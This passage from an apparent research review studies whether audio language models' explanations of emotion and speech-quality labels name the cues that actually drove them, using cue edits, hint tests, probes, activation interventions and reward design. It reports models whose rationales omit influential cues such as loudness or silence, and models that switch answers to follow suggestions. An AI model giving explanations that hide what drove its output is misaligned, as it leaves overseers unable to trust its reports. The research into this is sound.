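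The model's labels depend on loudness, but its rationales usually cite pitch. Of the 40 labels that changed, about 10 would probably have changed without the loudness edit, so the edit accounts for about 30. Even if all six rationales that mention loudness are among those 30, the other 24 or so omit the cue that changed the label.

The effect of loudness is well above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 21 points if we treat the edits as independent samples. For pitch, the interval is about −3.5 to 5.5 points, so the pitch edit may have had no effect. The model may still use pitch, since a larger edit might have changed more labels, or pitch might matter only when loudness changes with it. But a reader who sees "low pitch" in 80% of the rationales would expect pitch to have a much larger effect.

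The two naming rates in the table have different denominators. The rate among changed cases shows how often the model mentions a cue that changed its label. The rate among all rationales allows a fair comparison between cues, but it can hide omissions. If 144 of the 160 rationales for unchanged labels also cited loudness, its overall naming rate would be 75%, even though the model rarely mentioned loudness in the cases where it changed the label.

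These rates describe the model's overall behavior and can't show whether a particular rationale is right. A voice may be both low and slow, and either cue might be enough for the label "sad". Raising the pitch would then leave the label unchanged, but a rationale that cites low pitch would not be clearly wrong. The auditor should also compare the rationales before and after each edit. If the model still writes "low pitch" after a large rise in pitch, its rationale isn't tracking pitch, regardless of which cue decided the label.

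### Effects and explanations in text models

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison for text models, where a researcher can edit one fact in a question. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified as a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never gender.

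Their method compares two quantities for every concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, or CE. Let x be the question, C the concept, Y the answer, and c′ an alternative value of the concept:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D(P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the edit does not change the answer probabilities. The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its edited versions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. It is high when the explanations cite the more influential concepts more often.

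For emotion labels, the share of labels that change is a proxy for CE, and the naming rate is a proxy for EE. Matton and colleagues measure effect more finely. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question, because repeated answers can reveal a shift from 90% "sad" to 60% "sad" that a single answer would usually miss. They also pooled information across questions to make the estimates more stable.

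The study tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions. The brackets show 90% credible intervals, each of which has a 90% probability of containing the true score under the study's statistical model.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
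| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the three. The results for individual concepts are more informative. One medical question concerned the long-term treatment of a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but its explanations never presented it as an influence. They always cited her vital signs, whose effect was only 0.07. Pitch in the invented example is like the vital signs, a plausible reason with little influence.

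An auditor who uses the correlation should test at least six cues. With only two, the correlation is always +1, −1 or undefined, regardless of the size of the difference. The correlation also ignores how often the rationales name cues overall. If a model cited its most influential cue in 6% of rationales and the others in proportionally fewer, it would score a perfect 1 while leaving out nearly every influence. The auditor should therefore report the effects and naming rates alongside the correlation.

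### Judges of speech quality

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on recordings, but the models judged speech quality, not emotion. Developers use such judges to compare synthetic voices. Five of the six judges could compare two clips and explain their choice, while the sixth returned only a score.

For the loudness test, Huo and colleagues generated 80 sentences with four speech synthesisers and changed only the volume. Other tests compared a plainly worded sentence with a richer one with the same meaning, or a neutral reading with an emotional one by the same actor. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. The last row gives the choices of 15 listeners on a small sample of pairs.

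| Judge | Louder by 6 dB | Richer wording | Happy over neutral | Sad over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.392 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.566 | 0.664 | 0.470 | 0.366 |
| UniSRM | 0.575 | 0.846 | 0.598 | 0.555 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.591 | 0.755 | 0.551 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.616 | 0.701 | 0.558 | 0.372 |
| Average of the judges | 0.578 | 0.707 | 0.531 | 0.403 |
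| Human listeners | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.407 | 0.217 |

All five judges and the listeners preferred the louder clip, although turning up the volume does not improve a synthetic voice. The preference for richer wording stayed at 0.70 when Huo and colleagues added silence to the plain sentence to make the lengths equal, so it was not simply a preference for longer clips.

They then searched the rationales for words that named the edited property. For loudness, they checked only UniSRM's rationales. None contained a word such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% referred to amplitude, level or decibels. All used general terms such as "prosody" or "naturalness".

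This is limited evidence on its own, because UniSRM's preference of 0.575 means that the extra volume changed only a small share of its choices, so there was no effect of loudness for most of its rationales to mention. Huo and colleagues got stronger evidence by adding one second of silence to each end of a clip, which lowered UniSRM's preference for that clip to 0.069. The silence decided nearly every comparison, but only about 1% of the rationales used words such as "padding" or "leading", and none mentioned silence or duration.

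The judges did better when a clip contained the same sentence twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the repetition in 5.7% of its rationales, UniSRM in 10.5%, SpeechJudge-GRM in 21.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27.9%. For every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clip with the repetition lost more often when the rationale mentioned it. UniSRM, for example, rejected that clip in 80.6% of those cases and in 45.1% of the others. Mentions of the repetition were therefore somewhat predictive of the choice, but most rationales did not contain one.

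The audit counts words, so it can miss a cue that a rationale describes in other terms. If a judge model's rationale describes the louder clip as "clearer", the word may reflect the clip's volume. In one comparison, SpeechJudge-GRM scored a neutral reading 9 out of 10 and a sad reading by the same actor 2 out of 10. Its rationale listed flat intonation, slow pace and pauses as faults in the sad reading. A search for emotion words would find no mention of sadness, although these are several of the cues that convey it. For emotion rationales, an auditor should count "soft", "hushed" and "barely audible" as mentions of loudness, and have people check a sample of the rationales in which the search finds no mention of the cue.

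### Producing predicted errors

Editing is most convincing when it produces an error the researchers predicted. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, using sarcasm in English and Mandarin comedy. Qwen3-Omni mistook sincere lines for sarcasm more often when it was given the audio as well as the transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the same shift in Mandarin, but hardly any in English. The misjudged lines had a higher pitch and longer or more frequent pauses than the sincere lines the models judged correctly. Real sarcasm in the English recordings had a lower pitch, so the models seemed to be responding to a stereotype of expressive speech.

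Chen and colleagues tested this by imposing the pattern on a separate set of sincere lines that the models had judged correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the existing pauses. The two Qwen models then called 19% to 41% of the Mandarin lines and 34% to 61% of the English lines sarcastic, depending on the model and the version of the audio. The same edits, not adjusted for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, misled it in 5% to 17% of cases.

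Chen and colleagues did not include a sham edit, so the true effect is probably smaller. They chose lines that the models had previously judged correctly, and some of those answers might have changed on a second attempt even without an edit. The edits also lowered an automatic rating of sound quality. A reverse edit partly addresses this concern. Moving the pitch and pauses of misjudged lines back towards normal corrected 30% to 56% of the errors. If damaged sound alone made the models answer "sarcastic", the reverse edit should not have had the opposite effect. Unstable answers could still explain part of the change in both directions.

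The two cues also changed together, so the experiment cannot show whether pitch or pausing mattered more, or whether a rationale that cited only pitch was right. To find out, a researcher would need four versions of each line: the original, one with only the pitch raised, one with only the pauses lengthened, and one with both changes.

Qwen3-Omni writes its reasoning before it answers, and Chen and colleagues print its reasoning for one edited Mandarin line with raised pitch. Given the full recording, it described the voice as "light, cheerful, amused" and correctly labeled the line sincere. Given the transcript and a filtered recording that kept the pitch and rhythm but removed the words, it described a "strained, high-pitched" voice with "forced laughter" and labeled the line sarcastic. The second description mentions the raised pitch, but both recordings had the same pitch edit, so pitch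 alone cannot explain why the labels differed. Chen and colleagues use the reasoning as an illustration and do not measure how often it names the edited cues.

### Suggesting an emotion in the prompt

A label can also change because of something outside the recording, as DEAF's misleading prompts showed. To test whether rationales name such a cue, an auditor can use a hint test, as is done with text models, and add a hint such as "I think she sounds angry" to the prompt. As a control, the auditor replaces the hint with a sentence that has no emotional content, such as "I recorded this on Tuesday", and counts how often the label still switches to the hinted emotion. The auditor then checks what reason the rationale gives for each label that switched to the hinted emotion when the hint was present.

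The recording is identical each time, so no vocal cue can explain why the label switched. A faithful rationale would name the suggestion as the reason. If the model instead replaces "soft and low" with "sharp and tense", the suggestion has changed its description of the voice as well as its label. Measurements of the recording can show whether the new description is accurate. It could be, since the suggestion may have led the model to pick out a sharpness it had overlooked, but the rationale would still omit the suggestion that changed the label.

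An auditor can sort these reasons using the categories in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025). The paper used GPT-4.1 to classify whether the reasoning of models that take images and text relied on an influence, mentioned but discarded it, or did not mention it. Only reasoning that relied on the influence counted as faithful. For emotion, the rationales that don't mention the suggestion are worth dividing into those that cite a vocal cue and those that give another reason.

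#### How easily suggestions change answers

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested how suggesting a wrong answer affects five audio models on general questions about speech, music and other sounds. In one version, the prompt presented a wrong answer as fact, for instance by asking the model to analyse audio "about" that answer. In another, the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given a correct one. The table shows how many correct answers changed on the MMAR benchmark.

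| Model | Wrong answer assumed in the prompt | Wrong answer proposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 72.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 9.4% |

Four of the five models changed their answers far less often when a follow-up prompt corrected them than when the question assumed an answer. The follow-up prompt included the model's first answer, which may have helped the model keep to it. The figures count any change, but in most combinations of model and dataset, most changes were to the suggested answer. For an emotion model, a question that assumes the label, such as "Describe how the angry speaker sounds," may therefore be a harder test than a correction such as "Are you sure she isn't angry?" Yao and colleagues also found that changes to a wrong answer were much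 more common when both the question and the suggestion were spoken, so an auditor of a voice assistant should test spoken suggestions.

#### A model's own earlier guess

The suggestion can even come from the model itself, because software that follows a conversation often puts the model's previous emotion label into the next prompt. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this by giving Qwen2-Audio 120 clips from CREMA-D, each with no previous label and then with each of six possible labels.

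The model was right 72.5% of the time when it was given no previous label. When it was given one, its accuracy averaged 30.4%, and 65.7% of its answers changed. When the previous label was wrong, the model adopted it in 71.0% of cases. The effect ranged from 4.8% for the least influential emotion label to 98.2% for the most influential. Liu and colleagues also tried ten different instructions, seven of which told the model to ignore the previous label. It still adopted the wrong label at least 59.7% of the time.

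Liu and colleagues measured labels, not rationales, but their result matters to anyone who audits rationales from a conversation. If the model mistakenly labels one remark "angry" and carries that label over to the next, its second rationale may cite a tense voice that had no part in the decision. An auditor can detect this by submitting the second remark by itself. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues have the model judge each new clip without the previous label, then combine the results using a separate statistical rule.

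#### Whether the rationale would admit it

Balasubramanian and colleagues' results for images suggest that models acknowledge written hints more readily than visual influences. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the influences on their answers far more often than other models, whose rate was close to zero. But even the reasoning models mentioned visual influences, such as a thicker box around one object, less often than written hints. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that relying on an explicit hint seems more reasonable to the model.

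If the same holds for sound, a model's rationale might cite a written suggestion but still omit a change in loudness, so the suggestion test can't replace a test that edits the recording. The comparison is not exact, because a thicker box is irrelevant to the right answer, whereas loudness is a legitimate sign of emotion and there is no obvious reason for a rationale to omit it.

Some of the reasoning in the image study correctly supported one answer but abruptly ended with another. An emotion model might likewise describe a soft, sad voice and then give the suggested label "angry". The check for agreement between rationale and label would catch this without any edit.

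### Objections to cue editing

Vocal cues tend to change together. People who raise their voices usually raise their pitch as well, so a clip made louder without raising its pitch may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model may also represent loudness and pitch as a single property, something like vocal effort. It might then write "high pitch" when it responds to loudness, and the test would count a rough description as false. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without the others, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They suggest changing several concepts at once.

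Loudness and pitch are correlated in unedited speech, so a model that relied only on loudness would also appear to rely on pitch. An auditor can test for this by editing each cue alone and then both together. If neither edit alone changes many labels but the combination does, the model responds to the combination, and a rationale that cites either cue is partly right. The auditor can also score rationales by groups of related cues, so that "high pitch" counts as a mention of vocal effort. If a rationale fails even this lenient test, the correlation between cues does not explain the failure.

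Edits also leave traces in the sound, and the model may react to those instead of the cue. A sham edit, which rebuilds the voice at its original pitch, removes much of this problem but not all of it, since a large pitch shift distorts the voice more. Shifting the pitch up and down by several amounts helps separate the effect of pitch from that of distortion. If the model responds to pitch, raising and lowering it should affect the labels differently, and larger shifts should have larger effects. If both directions push the labels towards the same emotion, distortion is the more likely cause. Natural recordings can also be used as a check, because an actor's louder and quieter readings of the same sentence contain no traces of editing, although other cues will differ between them.

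Zaman and Srivastava's defence of brief explanations does not apply to a model like the one in the invented example, which usually mentions pitch but rarely mentions the loudness that changed its labels. An auditor can still allow for brevity by collecting several rationales for each clip, as Zaman and Srivastava did.

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who strongly favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. None gave its position as a reason. Some of the speech judges have a similar position bias. When SpeechJudge-GRM compared plain and rich wording and picked a winner, it chose the second clip 91.6% of the time, so Huo and colleagues had to use both orders.

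The fact that people can give fluent, sincere explanations that are wrong is no reason to trust a model's rationale. A company that relies on emotion labels needs to know what would change them, whether a person or a model explains them. A model can also be tested more thoroughly than a person, because an auditor can edit a recording and ask the model about it hundreds of times, which is rarely practical with a human judge.

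Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with common beliefs about what causes what, so an outsider who knows the situation would guess the same reasons. To test for this in an audio model, an auditor can give a text-only model the transcript and the label, without the recording, and ask which vocal cues probably led to the label. If the text-only model cites low pitch for "sad" as often as the audio model does, the audio model's mentions of pitch may be guesses from the label. An obvious explanation can still be correct, as when a model cites loudness for an angry shout and loudness did lead to the label. The most informative clips are therefore those where an unexpected cue changes the label, such as a quiet voice that the model labels "angry" only when the speech gets faster.

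## Looking inside the model for the cues it used

If a model gives a louder copy of a recording the same label, an auditor who sees only the output can't tell why. The model may have failed to detect the change, or detected it but not used it to choose the label. With open models, researchers can tell these cases apart by examining the activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a recording.

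### Three tools

A linear probe tests whether a layer of a model contains information about a property, such as the speaker's emotion. Researchers save the layer's activations for many recordings, then train a simple classifier to predict the property from them. The classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activations, and training adjusts only W and b, not the model itself. If the classifier can predict emotion for new speakers, the layer contains information about emotion, but the model may never use that information. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it could be in a form too complex for a linear classifier.

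An intervention tests whether particular activations affect the answer. Researchers switch off some neurons, add something to the activations, or swap in activations from another recording, then check whether the label changes. A change in the predicted direction shows that those activations can change the label, but not that they determined the original one, especially if the edit was much larger than the natural differences between recordings.

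An attribution map marks the parts of a recording that influenced the model's label. One method, occlusion, covers small patches of the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time) and measures how far the label's probability falls. The map doesn't show which features of the marked sound mattered. If a highlighted half-second is loud and high-pitched and also contains the word "hate", any or all of these could have influenced the label.

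### What reaches the language model

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, applied the first two tools to four open audio models. In two of their datasets, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same words in different emotions. VESUS has ten actors, who speak more than 250 neutral phrases in each emotion. Peng and Nuchged trained probes to distinguish happy, sad, angry and neutral recordings at the point where the converted sound enters the language model.

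Probes did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, even on copies of the audio encoders with random weights. The gain over those copies is therefore a fairer measure of what the models learned than the gain over guessing.

| Model | CREMA-D | Gain over random weights | VESUS | Gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92% | 35 points | 69% | 31 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88% | 28 points | 71% | 29 points |
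| DeSTA2.5 | Excluded (in its training data) | – | 72% | 32 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 54% | −6 points | 42% | −1 point |

Emotion was still readable in three of the models. In Phi-4, a probe partway through the audio encoder reached 84% on CREMA-D, but much of the information was lost before the language model could use it. On VESUS, no layer of the encoder exceeded 52%. Phi-4 preserved the difference between questions and statements (79%), so its weakness is specific to emotion. This weakness fits the model's poor results on RAVDESS and makes any Phi-4 rationale that credits the voice for an emotion label especially doubtful.

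### Present but unused

Peng and Nuchged then compared what the models represented with what they answered. For the internal side they used a logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. For the answers, they measured recall with the transcript alone, with the recording, and with a transcript that named the emotion, for example "(with sadness)". They calculated

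recovery = (recording − transcript alone) / (transcript with emotion − transcript alone)

On another acted dataset, for example, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the recording and 0.991 with the named emotion. Its recovery was therefore 0.473 / 0.784, or 60%.

Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 92% on CREMA-D but only 43% on VESUS, although its late layers separated the emotions well on both. DeSTA2.5 recovered 59% on VESUS, and Qwen2.5-Omni 48% on CREMA-D. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the models represented prosody but underused it in seven of 11 combinations of model and test. However, four of those seven concern questions and statements, and the pattern appeared in three of the seven combinations that tested emotion. The comparison is also demanding, because a written cue names the emotion, while an actor's voice can be ambiguous even to people.

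*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap when models described a voice in their own words. The recordings contain the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including sad, laughing and whispered. Probes throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model identified the style of 78% to 80% of the clips. But the model's descriptions matched the style in only 19.7% of cases, and in 1.2% for whispers.

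Qwen2.5-Omni described 53.7% of the clips correctly, including 93.9% of the whispers, although probes on its final layer did slightly worse (74%). Having more information that a probe could read did not mean a model used more of it. Part of the gap between probes and descriptions arises because the probe chose from seven styles while the models answered freely, so a model that called a whisper "calm" would be marked wrong.

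The same gap exists for individual cues. Peng and colleagues joined two utterances by the same speaker and asked which was higher in pitch. Probes on Gemma-4 12B's activations were correct 97.9% of the time, and probes on Qwen2.5-Omni's were correct 88.0% of the time. The models themselves scored 49.4% and 54.3%, and guessing would score 50%.

In the study of pain in speech, Li and colleagues found that a probe on an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder could detect pain with 74.1% balanced accuracy, while the model's answers were no better than chance. The information faded in later layers, but even in the final layers a linear model could account for about half of the variation in pitch level between recordings. Voice quality was hard to recover at any layer, which is a reason to distrust a rationale that calls a voice "hoarse".

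Li and colleagues also added measurements of the cues to the prompt. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two clips came from a speaker in more pain, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 81.7%. With the measurements and no recording, it reached 89.4%. The model could evidently use written measurements of loudness and pitch to judge pain, so its failure with the recordings alone was not due to an inability to interpret those cues.

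Training may affect how a model uses audio cues more than whether it detects them. In *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied general questions about sound. Before they trained Qwen2.5-Omni further, the recording already influenced how the model represented the answer options. Their training mainly strengthened the effect of the correct option's representation on the final choice.

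These gaps explain how a rationale can be acoustically accurate but still unfaithful, since the label and the rationale can draw on different information. A model can label the woman in the line "sad" because of her words, then use the pitch information in its activations to write, correctly, that her pitch is low. Better perception could therefore make rationales more accurate without making them more faithful.

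### Changing the activations

Peng and Nuchged's interventions tested whether the emotion information they had found could affect the answer. In the first, they subtracted the average activations for one emotion from those for another, then added a multiple of the difference at the position where the model produces its answer. For neutral and angry voices, this is

h′ = h + α(μ_angry − μ_neutral)

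where h is the original state, each μ is an average, and α sets the strength. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 37% of the angry recordings "angry" without the edit, 76% with α = 1 and 100% with α = 2. Across 18 combinations of model and contrast, every edit shifted the answers in the predicted direction, and 15 reached 100%. But strong edits also pushed some recordings of the opposite class over to the target answer, so they biased the model towards that answer instead of restoring its judgement.

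In the second intervention, Peng and Nuchged replaced a model's state for one recording with its state for a matching recording of the opposite emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, swapping in a happy recording's state multiplied the odds of "happy" over "sad" by about 25, and the reverse swap reduced them by a similar factor. The same swap in an early layer had almost no effect.

These edits show that the late-layer state affects the answer. This is not very surprising, because the edits in Qwen2.5-Omni were made at layer 26 of 28, where the state may represent the answer the model is about to give more than the voice it received.

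Peng and Nuchged looked for acoustic cues using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. In each combination, between 33 and 102 features accounted for 95% of the estimated influence on the answer. For neutral and angry voices on CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni's three most influential features had correlation strengths of 0.66 to 0.73 with loudness, but no more than 0.13 with pitch.

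These results don't show that a rationale citing loudness is right or that one citing pitch is wrong. The pitch measures captured rises and falls within a sentence, not whether the voice was high or low. Angry recordings also tend to be louder, so any feature that responds to anger will correlate with loudness, whatever cue it depends on.

#### Switching off neurons

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, recorded which neurons were active while three models labelled emotions correctly. For each emotion, they selected the 0.5% of neurons that most clearly favoured it over the next-highest one, then switched those neurons off. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over three datasets.

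| Model | On the selected emotion | On other emotions | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

Amplifying the same neurons raised accuracy on the selected emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points. When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the neurons that were active most often for an emotion, switching them off lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, so this damaged the model in general.

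This is good evidence that some neurons contribute to recognising particular emotions, but it doesn't show that those neurons respond to the voice. The recordings came from IEMOCAP, MELD and a podcast dataset, where the words also convey emotion, so a neuron that matters for anger could respond to shouting, insults or both. Repeating the experiment on recordings of the same sentences spoken with different emotions would rule out the words as an explanation, but it wouldn't separate the effects of loudness and pitch.

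### Strengthening the sound or weakening the text

Banerjee and colleagues looked for the internal cause of text dominance. Their behavioural test, the emotion part of which was described earlier, had 3,594 items covering emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. When the text conflicted with the voice, an average of 78% of answers across six models followed the text.

Banerjee and colleagues examined the internals of only one model, Qwen2-Audio. A probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the middle of the audio encoder onwards, and the information was still readable where the sound enters the language model. They conclude that faulty perception does not explain the model's failure. But gender is easier to detect than emotion, and they did not probe for emotion. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the emotional recordings alone was well above chance, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

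They first tried to strengthen the sound by multiplying its activations by up to five. This did not reduce text dominance, and at the highest setting the model's accuracy on a basic capability check fell from 100% to 10%. They also tried back-patching, which copies the audio's activations from a later layer into an early one so that the model processes them again. No setting closed more than 12% of the gap between the false label and the true one.

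Banerjee and colleagues found that back-patching failed on conflicts about tone, although earlier researchers had used it successfully when the text and the recording contained different words. When they rebuilt the original word-conflict test, back-patching failed there too. Accuracy on 300 items went from 20.7% to 21.3%, compared with a 16-point gain in the earlier work. They therefore call their null result on tone uninformative. The method may not suit conflicts about tone, or it may not have worked in their setup, which used different synthetic speech from the original.

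Reducing the text's influence worked better. While the model wrote a free-form description of the speaker, the researchers blocked its middle layers from attending to the false claim. The share of descriptions naming the false emotion fell from 100% to 38%, and the share naming the correct one rose from zero to 50%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the 38% figure was 21% to 57%. Accuracy did not fall on recordings whose accompanying text was true, so the block had not simply damaged the model.

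In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the final answer position from the claim had no effect, because the model had already copied information from the claim into its processing of the question and options. In the same way, a false suggestion could influence each sentence of a rationale as the model writes it. Banerjee and colleagues scored the descriptions for the emotion they named, so we don't know whether claims about pitch or loudness also changed.

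### Maps of the recording

Attribution maps seem closest to what an auditor wants, since they point to parts of the sound. *Beyond saliency* tests whether those parts contain the cues that experts expect. The model is a small classifier trained on spectrograms, not an audio language model, and it labelled 63% of CREMA-D recordings correctly. For each recording, the researchers measured six cues in the five most important 0.15-second windows.

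The results were mixed. In angry recordings, the highlighted parts were louder than the whole clip, as expected. However, their pitch was 2.55 semitones lower, and experts associate anger with high pitch. In happy recordings, the pitch of the highlighted parts was 6.79 semitones higher, as expected. In sad recordings, their average pitch was only around 30 Hz, far below a normal speaking voice. Many of those parts probably contained pauses or unvoiced sounds that the software counted as having zero pitch.

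Checking whether a map agrees with experts measures its plausibility, much as human ratings of a written rationale do, but doesn't show whether the map is faithful. A map that always highlighted the loudest moments of angry recordings would agree with the experts even if the classifier relied on something else. If a classifier had learned to detect anger from background noise, a faithful map would highlight the noise and disagree with the experts.

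### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the internal evidence with the cue given in a rationale. Peng and Nuchged collected single words or letters, Zhao and colleagues collected multiple-choice answers, and the classifier in *Beyond saliency* cannot generate text. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) comes close by comparing Qwen3-Omni's middle layers with a caption the model wrote. With the recording, those layers could reveal emotion that the caption left out. But the caption was emotion-free and did not justify a label, so the omission is not evidence of an unfaithful rationale.

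The missing experiment would combine the cue edits from the previous section with an intervention. Take the rationale in which Qwen2.5-Omni attributed "angry" to the "tone and intensity" of the voice, and suppose that "intensity" means loudness. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect labels and rationales for fixed-sentence recordings, and note the cues that each rationale names.
2. Make louder and quieter copies of a separate set of recordings. Subtract the average activations for the quiet copies from those for the loud ones to find the direction that represents loudness. Using copies of the same recordings keeps loudness separate from anger.
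3. Remove the loudness information from the activations for the original recordings. If u is the loudness direction, scaled to length one, and m is the average activation, the edited state is h′ = h − ((h − m) · u)u.
4. Train new probes to confirm that loudness is no longer readable and that pitch and pace still are. Remove a random direction as a control.
5. Ask for the label and the rationale again, and record which of them changes.

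For a rationale that gives loudness as the reason for the label, the results would mean the following.

| Label changes | Description of loudness changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Loudness affected both, so the rationale named a cue that mattered |
| No | Yes | The model described the loudness but did not need it for the label |
| Yes | No | The rationale named the right cue, but may have guessed it from the label or the words |
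| No | No | The remark about loudness may be a stock phrase |

The second row shows the accurate but unfaithful rationale, unless another cue was also enough to produce the label. The researcher could check for this by removing loudness and pitch together.

If the model writes a rationale before it gives the label, loudness can also affect the label through the word "loud" in that rationale. The researcher should run step 5 twice, once with the original rationale held fixed and once with the model free to write a new one. If the label changes only in the second run, loudness affected it through the rationale.

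The experiment requires access to the model's activations, so outside auditors cannot run it on closed systems such as Gemini. They have to edit the recording and compare the outputs instead.

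## Training models to give reasons that match their decisions

The tests described so far check a finished model for unfaithful rationales, but developers can also try to train a model not to produce them. Most recent attempts use reinforcement learning. For each recording, the model writes several answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the reward covers only the label, the model can write almost anything as its rationale. Developers therefore add rewards for the rationale, which differ in which of the four questions they address.

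### EmotionThinker

Wang and colleagues first built EmotionCoT-35K, a set of 35,000 recordings (about 200 hours) with written rationales. The recordings come from five datasets, including IEMOCAP and MELD. Software measured each speaker's pitch, energy and pace, traced the intonation, found the stressed words and estimated the speaker's gender and age group. The researchers gave GPT-4o these results, the transcript and the correct emotion, and it wrote a rationale of 50 to 200 words.

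The prompt instructed GPT-4o to explain why the speaker was expressing the given emotion, but to reason as if it did not know the emotion and reach it as a conclusion. This may have helped, since Lee and colleagues found in their maths experiment that asking a teacher model to derive a known answer did less harm than asking it to justify one. But the prompt also allowed GPT-4o to "omit or downplay" cues that seemed unimportant. Given the label "sad", it could therefore mention a low pitch and leave out a normal pace. The measurements keep the individual claims fairly accurate, but a model trained on such text may learn to choose cues that suit a label.

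Wang and colleagues then trained the model on prosody, producing EmotionThinker-Base. Besides the questions about single cues, this stage included exercises in which they altered the pitch, energy or speed of one utterance, joined the versions together and asked the model for their order, such as "low, high, medium". The words are the same in every version, so the model has to use the sound. The stage was meant to improve acoustic accuracy, and it ended with training on 5,000 of the written rationales.

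#### The reward

The last stage was reinforcement learning, with eight answers per recording and this reward:

reward = 0.3 × format + 1.0 × label + 0.5 × τ × reasoning

The format score is 1 if the answer has the required layout, and the label score is 1 if the emotion matches the dataset's label. The reasoning score comes from a reward model, a second network that grades rationales from 1 to 5 on factual alignment, interpretative quality, completeness and fluency. The score is a weighted average of these grades divided by 5, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.

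To train the reward model, Wang and colleagues gave 20,000 EmotionCoT rationales full marks and had GPT-4o write worse versions with specified flaws, such as false facts in fluent prose. The reward model could therefore learn to distinguish factual errors from clumsy writing. They describe each training example as a prompt, a rationale and four grades. If the prompt contained neither the recording nor its measurements, the reward model could only score how plausible the facts sounded.

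The trust weight τ reduces the reasoning reward when the grades look unreliable. It is 1 if the correct answers in a group have a mean reasoning score at least as high as the wrong ones. Otherwise it is

τ = exp(mean for correct answers − mean for wrong answers)

Suppose the correct answers have an average reasoning score of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.8. Then the trust weight is τ = exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. A correct answer with a reasoning score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.6 ≈ 1.55, and a wrong answer with a score of 0.8 gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63. Without the trust weight, they would get 1.60 and 0.70, so the weight lowers the rewards only slightly. It also multiplies every reasoning score in the group by the same number, so it never changes which rationale scores best. When all eight labels are correct and all eight layouts are valid, the reasoning score alone determines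 which answers the training favours.

The trust weight is based on the assumption that good rationales go with correct labels, but a rationale can accurately report how a model reached a wrong label. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, a test of faithfulness should treat errors and successes alike.

#### Accuracy and reasoning quality come apart

Wang and colleagues trained several versions to find out what each part contributed. GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

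| Training | Label accuracy | Reasoning score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosody training and 5,000 rationales only | 52.6% | 3.41 |
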